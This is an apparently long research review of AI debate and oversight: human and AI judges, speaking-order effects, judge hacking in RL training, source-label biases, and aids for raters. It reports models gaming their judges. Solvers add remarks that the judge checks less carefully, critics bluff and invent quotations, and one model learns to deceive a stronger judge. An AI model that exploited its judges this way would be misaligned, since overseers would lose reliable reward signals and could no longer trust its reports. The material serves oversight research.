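Some judges did reason well from the evidence. In the necklace story, the thief wore shoes with pointed heels, which left marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect was a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the participants who explained their verdict, 34 relied on physical evidence such as the heel marks, and 29 of them accused the right person. Only 4 of the other 16 did, and many of those who were wrong had considered that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets.

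Across all four stories, people who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to such evidence might help. But nearly all of the explanations that cited physical evidence came from the two stories that people found easiest. In the story of a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. How much the advice helps may depend on how good the physical evidence in a case is.

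### Who speaks first

The largest effect in Liu and colleagues' study came from speaking order rather than the devices. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

If speaking first makes this much difference, it matters more than any rhetorical device they tested. However, the researchers fixed the speaking order for each story. The true side spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, and second in the ones about a missing briefcase and a school trophy. The 369 participants therefore provide only four independent comparisons. The result could mean that people favour whoever speaks first, or that the evidence in two of the stories happened to point towards the innocent suspect.

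The scores for each story don't show whether speaking order affected the verdicts. Among people who explained their verdict, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The first speaker won clearly in three stories and about half the time in the fourth, which might well happen by chance even if order had no effect. But the six AI models found the culprit slightly more often in the ordinary versions of the trophy and briefcase stories, where the true side spoke second, so those cases were not obviously weaker.

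Researchers would need to run the same debate in both orders to find out whether speaking order affects judges. Carro and colleagues did this with their written debates, partly because earlier work had suggested that the second speaker can have an advantage when it sees the first speaker's argument. A developer can easily do the same. If two judges read the same debate in opposite orders, a general preference for the first speaker should cancel out.

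In the briefcase story, seven in ten people accused the innocent suspect. This is a more serious problem because extra votes would not correct the error. Over the whole study, judges were right about 51% of the time, with or without a device. That average combines stories in which debate usually led people to the truth with one in which it usually misled them.

### Better than one adviser and still often wrong

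The experiments are easier to compare when we know what evidence the judge had. The 51.5% figure for Liu and colleagues comes from adding up their reported results.

| Experiment | Judges and questions | What vouched for the facts | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022, two studies) | People who had not read the full story | Excerpts, in some conditions | No improvement | The same task without arguments |
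| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 people in several roles; 154 debates, 96 consultancies | Software checked quotations | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | The same group; 87 debates, 76 consultancies | Software checked quotations | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Human judges, AI debaters, the same reading test | Software checked quotations | 88% | 60% with the question alone |
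| COVID-19 and climate experiment (2025) | People with mainstream or skeptical views | General knowledge and the advisers' word | About 70% | 4 to 10 points lower with consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | 92 people after debate, 80 after consultancy | The debaters' word | 57.6%, up from 41.3% | 48.8% with consultancy, down from 51.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, confidence-weighted votes | 72 groups of three | The debaters' word | 65.3%, up from 45.8% | 62.5% with simple majority votes |
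| Liu and colleagues | 369 people, 68 debates on four detective stories | Rules against inventing facts | 51.5% | 8.6-point shift towards the side with a device |

Accuracy was highest where software verified the quotations. That fits the idea that judges do well when someone else checks where claims come from, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. The judges of the story debates were often practised, could usually hear more rounds, and had no prior beliefs to overcome. Liu and colleagues' participants also had reliable facts but did no better than chance. Nobody has yet tested the idea directly by running the same debates with and without verified quotations and comparing the verdicts of similar people.

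Carro and colleagues say their results support debate, while Liu and colleagues say in their title that biases compromise it. These findings are compatible because the studies tested different things, and an opponent can make judges more accurate on average while still leaving them open to influence by style. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, and compared debate with a single adviser. Liu and colleagues compared debates with one another to see whether something other than the truth could change the result. They had no single adviser and did not ask for people's views beforehand.

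Reading a debate raised accuracy by about 10 points across Carro and colleagues' three groups, to 58.6%. If a device on the false side moved verdicts by 8.6 points there too, accuracy would fall to 50%, erasing almost all of that gain. If the honest side used the device, accuracy would rise to about 67%. The comparison is rough because the subjects and debaters were different, but it suggests that a modest stylistic advantage can affect accuracy as much as having an opponent does.

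In training, however, both debaters would usually be copies of the same model, so they would learn the same ways to persuade the judge. If jargon worked equally well for both sides, both would use it and neither would gain. The judge would have to read worse prose, but the verdict could still depend on the facts. A model trained on human ratings of single answers has no opponent to offset such tricks.

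Debate is at risk from devices that help a false case more than a true one. Fallacies are a plausible example, because an honest debater with good evidence has less use for them. Another is appealing to something the judge wrongly believes, which only the dishonest side can do. Liu and colleagues' estimate of 8.6 points averages over devices used on both sides, so it can't show whether dishonest debaters benefited more. Liu and colleagues also told their debaters which device to use, and Carro and colleagues assigned theirs fixed positions and did no training, so neither experiment can show what debaters would learn to do if their only reward were winning over the judge.

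## Training runs that use a weaker AI as judge

Researchers have to train debaters to find out what they learn when winning is their only reward, and training takes far more verdicts than people can supply. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so the longest runs needed at least 1.2 million verdicts. One person working full-time would need about 30 years to give that many at three minutes each, the time Wen and colleagues gave evaluators for a reading question.

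Hiring more people would only partly help. The verdicts on each batch of outputs change the model before it writes the next batch, so training would have to wait for the raters at every step. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that developers usually collect human labels in advance, and that these labels fit the model less well as it changes. Length is another obstacle, since a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens.

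Developers can instead use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model judges the answers. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to train each generation of models with the previous generation as judge, while people design the rules and audit the results. A weaker judge can also stand in for a human supervisor, but imperfectly. It usually resembles the model it judges more closely than a person does, so a person might make different mistakes. A human rater would also probably grow suspicious after seeing the same odd remark many times, while a judge that is never updated would keep responding to it in the same way.

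### Mathematics with a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They left the judge unchanged during training. It could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge decides, without an answer key, whether the final answer is right. The judge gives eight separate verdicts, and the model's reward is the share in favour. In debate, the same model also plays a critic, and the judge reads the critique along with the solution. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with rewards from the answer key. In the other runs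 they used the key only to measure accuracy.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects. FP and TN are the same counts for wrong answers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80% and its coefficient is 0.52. If it later accepts 68 right answers and 25 wrong ones, its accuracy drops only to 73%, but its coefficient drops to 0.25 because its approval is now much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

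In the baseline, reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell. The solver's accuracy rose and then declined, much as in earlier work on overoptimisation. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of dropping. Peak accuracy on test problems was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key.

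Debate's peak accuracy is only two percentage points higher than the baseline's, but comparing peaks makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice. A developer without the answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would probably train the baseline for too long and lose more than two points. Debate's stability is therefore more useful than its higher peak.

The 45% figure is also rather uncertain. It comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key, and the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training may explain part of the delay in judge hacking, but it less obviously explains the higher peak.

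The baseline solver learned to write with more authority, skip steps and add remarks that influenced the judge without improving the mathematics. One kind of remark appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge itself had not changed, but the solver had learned to write solutions that the judge checked less carefully.

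These habits carried over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the model rewarded by the answer key did much better on its training problems than on unfamiliar ones. The gap was smaller for the model rewarded by the AI judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model can therefore exploit a judge's systematic errors on questions the model has never seen.

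Asking the judge to choose between two solutions, as raters often do in RLHF, did not help. In a preliminary test, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge based its choices partly on things other than correctness. When the solver had to number its steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the solver spent effort on the format.

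### Critics that mislead the judge

Adding a critic gave the judge a second source of misleading text. In early experiments without a length limit, critiques grew much longer. The critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess, which kept training stable. They think critics will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

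A word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake, and it doesn't make the critic honest. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over ambiguous wording.

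Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because the developer will discard the critique and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. The approach works only if the judge still rewards good solutions more often than bad ones.

To see how a less capable judge would perform, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely bluffed and made up quotations. The judge was easily swayed, even though it could see the problem and the solution. Software like that used in the successful experiments with human judges could have flagged an invented quotation immediately.

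Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable. The solver trained this way was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a single critique. The solver began using emphatic formatting and accusing the critic in its replies, but the judge nevertheless paid more attention to the mathematics.

A critic that can identify the right answer may still be unable to convey it to a judge. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when trained on the answer key, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

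Debate training can improve a solver even while its judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues discuss another 2026 experiment, on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver's accuracy rose but critics learned to mislead the judge by attacking solutions in harsh, emotional language, regardless of their merit. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why the experimenters artificially restricted its reasoning.

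Accuracy could still rise. Suppose, for example, that a judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and harsh critiques cut these rates to 30% and 10%. The solver wins far less often, but right solutions are still accepted at three times the rate of wrong ones. Training can continue to reward correctness as long as the judge accepts right solutions at a higher rate.

Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told both the solver and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The solver gradually stopped following that instruction and solved the problems properly, while the critic kept inventing errors. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. This was a mild test, since an instruction to mislead is probably easier to train away than a habit the model has already learned.

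### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested how a critic affects individual verdicts, without any training. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed an answer, and another, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal.

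The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages one score for identifying right answers with another for identifying wrong ones. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, marked every answer right when given only the proposer's side. Its accuracy was 60.8%, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378 because it caught no errors.

Debate raised judges' macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer on three of the five model pairings, and made no significant difference on the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted incorrect answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the error, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

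The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Being better at checking answers than at producing them was not enough, since every model had that advantage. The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the critic-judge pairings that improved, judges checked the answer for themselves in 91% to 100% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the others, judges did so in only 16% to 53% and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

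This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. In June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems and reported gains on five of eight pairings. But on one of these five, the judge scored 0.750 with the answer alone, 0.682 after hearing the proposer defend it, and 0.746 with debate, so debate only avoided the harm done by one-sided advocacy.

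The update also weakens the claim that judges were checking carefully. For the stronger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think the judge probably often approved the critic's verdict without much scrutiny. The high checking rates don't contradict this, because they cover only verdicts that were correct. But critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which would lower the judge's recall even without deference.

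Julian Michael, who led the earlier study of human debaters, objected that a critic free to agree is more like a grader's assistant than an opponent in a debate. He also worried that macro-F1 would favour debate by rewarding balanced guesses. Elasky and colleagues recalculated their main results with a measure on which any random guesser scores zero, and the gains remained. They agreed that their set-up was not adversarial and said they wanted to train models in both kinds of debate.

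An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters in a fully adversarial game and reported more accurate verdicts on reading questions. The experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, so such training can improve arguments but can't show whether a model would learn to choose the right answer.

### The quality of the judge

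Kenton and colleagues say reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) questions whether this gap in strength is what matters. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics against a range of frozen judges, with no critic. The table shows results for a model with half a billion parameters over 150 training steps.

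| Judge (parameters) | Model's accuracy, start → end | Answers the judge accepted, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

All four judges were larger than the half-billion-parameter model they judged, but none improved it, and the weakest nearly destroyed its ability to solve the problems. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its model began accepting wrong answers about 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller advantage. Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge and could not formally separate the effect of a judge's own ability from that of its advantage over the model. Rewards from an answer key did not measurably improve the half-billion-parameter model either,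 but they raised a larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, while judges left that model's accuracy about the same or lowered it.

Judges accepted even very simple mistakes. The largest Qwen judge approved a solution that correctly found three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. A person could catch that error without knowing who wrote the solution, but only by checking the final addition.

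### Labels and citations

Mathematics problems like these give a judge almost no reason to ask where a claim comes from. Other experiments have tested whether language models consider where claims come from when sources disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web passages that answered a disputed question in opposite ways, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on how closely a passage matched the question. Adding scientific references to a passage did little to make it more convincing and sometimes made it less convincing.

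Those models are now old, and the test left out web addresses and publication dates, so it could not show whether the models would have given more weight to a health authority than to a kettle company. It does suggest that reference lists, which impressed Wineburg and McGrew's historians, had little effect on early chatbots.

Newer models do respond to named sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and events, and attributed each version to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

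Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse these preferences. A model with this weakness might count five reports of one laboratory's measurement as five pieces of evidence. In a multiple-choice test, Schuster and colleagues used additional training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

Labels also influence models that judge answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapped them. Six judge models tended to prefer answers labelled as an expert's, then an unspecified human's, then an AI's, then an unknown author's. For GPT-4o, source labels shifted verdicts on factual questions by about 6 percentage points, while labels dating the answers to 1950 or 2025 shifted them by 30. The judges' explanations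 almost never mentioned the source, so a developer who read only the explanations would have missed its influence.

Marioriyad and colleagues think a faithful judge should ignore such labels. That is too strict when the judge can't settle a question from the content, since an expert's answer is more likely to be right and an answer from 1950 may be out of date. But the labels were only assertions in the prompt. A model in training could learn to make similar assertions about itself, and a judge that accepted them would be relying on provenance it hadn't checked.

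Giving a judge the means to check claims doesn't always solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes AI judges that could inspect a database after another system had moved its contents. Two judges confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also read a false warning attributed to an expert. It deferred to the supposed expert and marked the job as a failure. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites related work in which AI judges of citations accepted claims that the cited passage did not support.

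In the closest comparison with people, Hou and colleagues had four AI judges assess the same scientific answers as human researchers. On the larger dataset, a one-standard-deviation increase in the diversity of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with the AI judges and by 1.8 points with the researchers. Three of the four AI judges also favoured longer answers, while the researchers showed no significant preference for length.

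When Hou and colleagues altered the years in reference lists, all four judges penalised incorrect past years more than impossible future ones. An impossible year is a much clearer sign that a reference is wrong, so the judges were not simply looking for signs of fabrication. Unlike the researchers, the judges could not open the cited sources, and Hou and colleagues recommend giving AI judges that access.

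On this evidence, AI judges respond to source labels and citation patterns, sometimes more than people do, but are not reliably better than people at determining whether a source supports a claim. More capable judges are less affected by some surface cues. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of verdicts from the strongest group. Juries of AI judges helped less than expected because their members tended to make the same mistakes.

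### Questions without an answer key

These training runs make it more plausible that a model could find and exploit a human judge's systematic errors. They also suggest that an opponent can slow this down even when the judge stays weak. A human judge might recognise some of the crude tricks that worked on AI judges, but earlier experiments found that verbosity, confident explanations and invented evidence can sway people too. The word limits that restrained the critics in Kenton and colleagues' work might therefore also help human judges, though the right limit could be quite different.

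The results provide less evidence about judges who ignore where claims come from, because a mathematics solution, unlike a claim about the nitrate level in a particular well, contains nearly everything needed to check it.

Training failures are also harder to notice when nobody has an answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, in place of the answer key on such tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried a version of this on general instructions, including creative writing. They trained smaller judges to imitate a stronger one, used the smaller judges to train a language model, and had the stronger judge score the results.

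When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, the model's reward rose but the stronger judge's scores eventually fell, which made the problem visible. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, both sets of scores rose. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had learned to deceive the stronger judge as well. The same kind of answer won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public creative-writing test judged by a different AI model. The two kinds of smaller judge had agreed with the stronger judge to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers, so that agreement did not predict their different results in training.

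Human auditors caught the deception in this case because it was obvious to anyone who read the finished answers. Auditors would have to open the sources to catch subtler errors, such as a real citation that doesn't support a claim. None of these training runs used questions whose answers depended on outside sources, so they don't show whether an opponent would keep a model honest about its evidence when the judge never looks at that evidence.

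## Trials of ways to help judges

If raters seldom open the pages an answer cites, a developer could teach them to do so, show them evidence already checked by a program or another person, or ask for their verdicts later and in a different form. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, mostly on students and chatbot users and only occasionally on people who rate AI output for a living.

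### Courses in lateral reading

The most direct remedy is to teach raters to check sources the way professional fact checkers do. In *College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course* (2021), Breakstone, Smith and colleagues added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course. Students watched videos, practised on nutrition websites, and then saw recordings of a researcher checking the same sites. Before and after the modules, they judged a website that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change and has taken money from fossil-fuel companies. They knew they could open a new tab and search.

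Only 3 of the 87 students read laterally before the course, compared with 67 after it. The number who read laterally and correctly questioned the site rose from 2 to 36. The other 31 who read laterally after the course either decided the site was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. Students also relied less on surface cues, and the number who took links or citations as a sign that the site was trustworthy fell from 21 to 7. All the students took the course, so there was no untaught comparison group, but repeating a similar test is unlikely to explain a rise from 3 to 67 in lateral reading.

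The Digital Polarization Initiative taught lateral reading at eleven American colleges and universities. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports results from one of them, where the same four instructors taught sections with and without the lessons. The lessons took six class sessions and included three homework assignments. Afterwards, students judged four pieces of online content, some of them accurate, so students could not do well by distrusting everything. The 136 students who had taken the lessons both read laterally and judged correctly on an average of 1.07 of the four problems, compared with 0.03 for the 94 students who had not taken them.

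The comparison group makes this strong evidence that the lessons worked, but even the taught students failed nearly three-quarters of the problems. They did best on dubious-looking news stories, with 44% fully correct, and worst, with 14%, on material from organisations with a stake in the subject, such as a mining association's video about coal. The kettle company's page in the well-water example is also material of this kind.

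Before the lessons, these students correctly answered about three-quarters of the items on a test of media knowledge, but only 7% read laterally and judged correctly on at least one problem, so a lack of media knowledge was not what had held them back. Telling raters that sources can be biased would probably achieve little unless they also practiced looking sources up.

Shorter courses have reached more people. The Conversation's *College students are bombarded by misinformation*, written by a developer of the lessons, describes a course at Georgia State University in which 3,488 students spent 150 minutes on the subject over a semester. Their scores rose by 18%, but this trial also lacked a control group. An earlier trial, reported in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), had one. High-school teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months,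 and according to The Conversation, their students nearly doubled their ability to find good information compared with the control group.

### Whether the skill lasts and carries over

The best evidence that these gains last comes from CTRL-F, a Canadian programme for pupils in grades 7 to 12. CIVIX's *The Evidence*, a summary by the charity that runs the programme, reports that pupils read laterally 11% of the time before the programme and 59% a week after it. A test six weeks after the programme showed no decline, but only 994 pupils took it, and most pupils in the trial had no comparison group.

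*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which literacy gains from other training eroded without reinforcement, and in which an hour of in-person training in India did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. Raters might keep the skill longer than students because they would use it every day, but they might drop it quickly if they were paid per verdict.

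There is little evidence on whether the skill carries over to text written by AI. The closest trial is *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who attended a short workshop on AI with 40 who did not. Soon afterwards, those who attended were better at handling a chatbot's answers on science problems. The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and they did not test whether the effect lasted. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson that applies lateral reading to chatbots, but does not report a trial of it.

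Some of what the courses teach should apply unchanged to chatbot answers. Besides asking who runs a website, students in the Digital Polarization Initiative learned to search for trusted coverage of a claim and to trace the claim to its original source. A rater who searched for "nitrate" and "boiling" would probably find a health authority's advice within a minute, without knowing anything about the model that wrote the drafts.

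A developer might be able to help judges without giving them a course. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* describes an experiment that showed members of the public fact-checking tips in a pop-up window and offered some of them money for accuracy. Payment improved their judgements, even of technical reports. The benefit of the tips is harder to establish because participants could ignore them.

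### Minutes per verdict

Judges need to be taught to check sources only once, but each check takes time. Looking into the two sources behind the polished well-water answer would take about seven minutes at the speed of Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes for an entire reading question.

Some paid evaluators get far more time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT to critique short programs. The contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per program, and could run the code and look things up. How long a rating task lasts is therefore partly a budget decision.

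In a thousand hours, raters can give 20,000 verdicts at three minutes each, 6,000 at ten, or 1,200 at fifty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so fifty minutes per verdict would leave a developer with too few. Ten minutes might be a good compromise. If raters share a bias, 20,000 hurried verdicts mostly measure that bias more precisely, while 6,000 careful ones might reduce it. If their errors are random, the 20,000 are probably more useful. UK AISI lists this trade-off between time to reflect and quantity of data among its open questions.

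### Answers that bring their evidence with them

Developers can save raters time by having the model present its evidence alongside the answer. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, collect passages, and write an answer that cited them. Raters comparing two answers could then check claims against the passages without researching the subject from scratch. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best model's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

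References help raters see whether a claim has support, but the model chooses the references. Nakano and colleagues warned that a capable enough model trained this way would pick sources that raters find convincing, even if those sources did not fairly represent the evidence.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that gave raters a stricter guarantee by attaching a word-for-word quotation to its answer. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Answers passed both tests on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. When the model could decline the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

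A quotation can support an answer that is false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a text about the company's slogan. The quotation was genuine and matched the answer, and the same would be true of a quotation from the kettle company's page.

With verified quotations, raters therefore don't have to check what a page says, but they still have to ask who wrote it and why. Verification is still very useful, because Seo and colleagues found that search-enabled models often misreport their sources. Its usefulness is also consistent with the high accuracy of judges in the debates where software checked quotations.

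### Tools for checking beside the chatbot

Another approach leaves the answer unchanged and adds a way to check it. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, gave 477 people a health assistant that supplied false information. One group saw a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong. Two groups had a button that checked whether evidence backed the answer, which one group had to press and the other could choose to press. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button.

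The warning icon alone did not lower trust, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. This rate was much higher than in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where people hovered over citations in about one answer in ten. But Liao and Sundar's participants saw only one answer each, and some of the claims were startling, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People judging their hundredth answer of the day might press the button less often.

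Every answer in this experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The results do not show whether people would still trust a true answer after checking it. A button that reports on the evidence should help users tell true from false better than the AI labels that Altay and Gilardi tested on headlines, as long as its reports are right. Users then depend on whoever built the button to choose good sources.

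In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) offered people an ordinary web search instead. Each of the 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that got three of them right. A button opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

Most participants either visited pages other than AI tools on all six questions (82 people) or never did (63 people). Whether someone looked elsewhere depended almost entirely on the person rather than the question, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to do so. This gives a developer some reason to select raters by watching how they work, since a person's habits on a few questions would predict their habits on the rest.

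When the chatbot was wrong, however, participants who visited more pages were not significantly more accurate, whether those were ordinary pages or other AI tools. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who researched each question for about 20 minutes, had similar trouble. But Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results, so someone who searched would often have found the same mistake. The experiment shows that searching is a poor defence against errors that are widespread online, but it may be weak evidence about errors that only a model makes.

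The chatbot always linked to its sources, but the browsing records show that those links made up only 1% of the pages participants visited outside AI tools. Participants who checked an answer nearly always did their own searches. Those searches could find a health authority's advice on nitrate, but they would not reveal that a page the chatbot cited was about germs. A rater who has to score the citations as well as the answer would need to open the cited pages as well as search.

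The whole session, including the questionnaires, took about 20 minutes on average, or less than three and a half minutes per question. Many rating jobs could include this much checking, but it was not enough on hard questions.

A tool can also do the judging itself. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed news items with an AI fact checker. Their accuracy was 21% higher with its help, but by the fourth week their unaided judgement was 15.3% worse than at the start. The study had 67 participants, according to MIT Media Lab, so the size of the decline is uncertain. A rater who always has the tool may need unaided judgement only to notice when the tool is wrong.

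### Critiques written by a model

A critic model reads the answer before the judge does and points out its faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries of passages from stories and articles. They asked people to list as many faults as they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Half the time, people also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

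The writers of some summaries had planted a fault that was hard to detect. People found the planted fault 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them, and took about as long either way. This is a large benefit, although people with the critiques still missed more than half of the planted faults.

The critiques also led readers to make more invalid complaints. Readers averaged 0.96 valid complaints per summary with critiques and 0.62 without. The writers judged 71% of complaints valid with critiques and 73% without. Together, these figures imply that invalid complaints rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The effect on training depends on whether an invalid complaint is as likely to count against a good answer as against a bad one.

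McAleese and colleagues trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, on computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that they could rate critiques against known faults. The same contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write the kind of critique the contractors rated highly.

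The critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code for a median of 50 minutes. For example, it flagged a program that was meant to restrict access to one folder but checked only how the file's path began, so a folder with a similar name would get through. It also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique and edited it were about as thorough as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. They often deleted its comments, so they were not accepting everything it wrote.

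McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who could see the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters reviewed flawless-rated answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%. The comparison is uneven because the first group includes only answers the critic had flagged, and some raters may have deferred to it. Even so, a critic that directs raters to answers more likely to have serious problems is useful.

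A simple calculation shows what invented faults could do. Take the rater from the earlier example, who chooses the polished wrong answer over the plain right one 55% of the time. Suppose a critic finds fault with 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and that the rater rejects an answer when it is the only one criticised. When the critic objects to both or neither, the rater chooses as before. The chance of picking the right answer is then

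0.6 × 0.8 + (1 − 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4) × 0.45 = 0.68

The rater's accuracy was 45% without the critic, so the majority verdict of many such raters would go from usually wrong to usually right. But suppose that on some kind of question the critic faults only 20% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, perhaps because confident prose biases it too. The rater's accuracy on those questions falls to 37%, and pooling verdicts lowers it further. McAleese and colleagues warn of this possibility, noting that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. They did not test the effect of training a model on the assisted verdicts. Kenton and colleagues later did so with an AI judge, and needed word limits to stop the critic from exploiting the judge.

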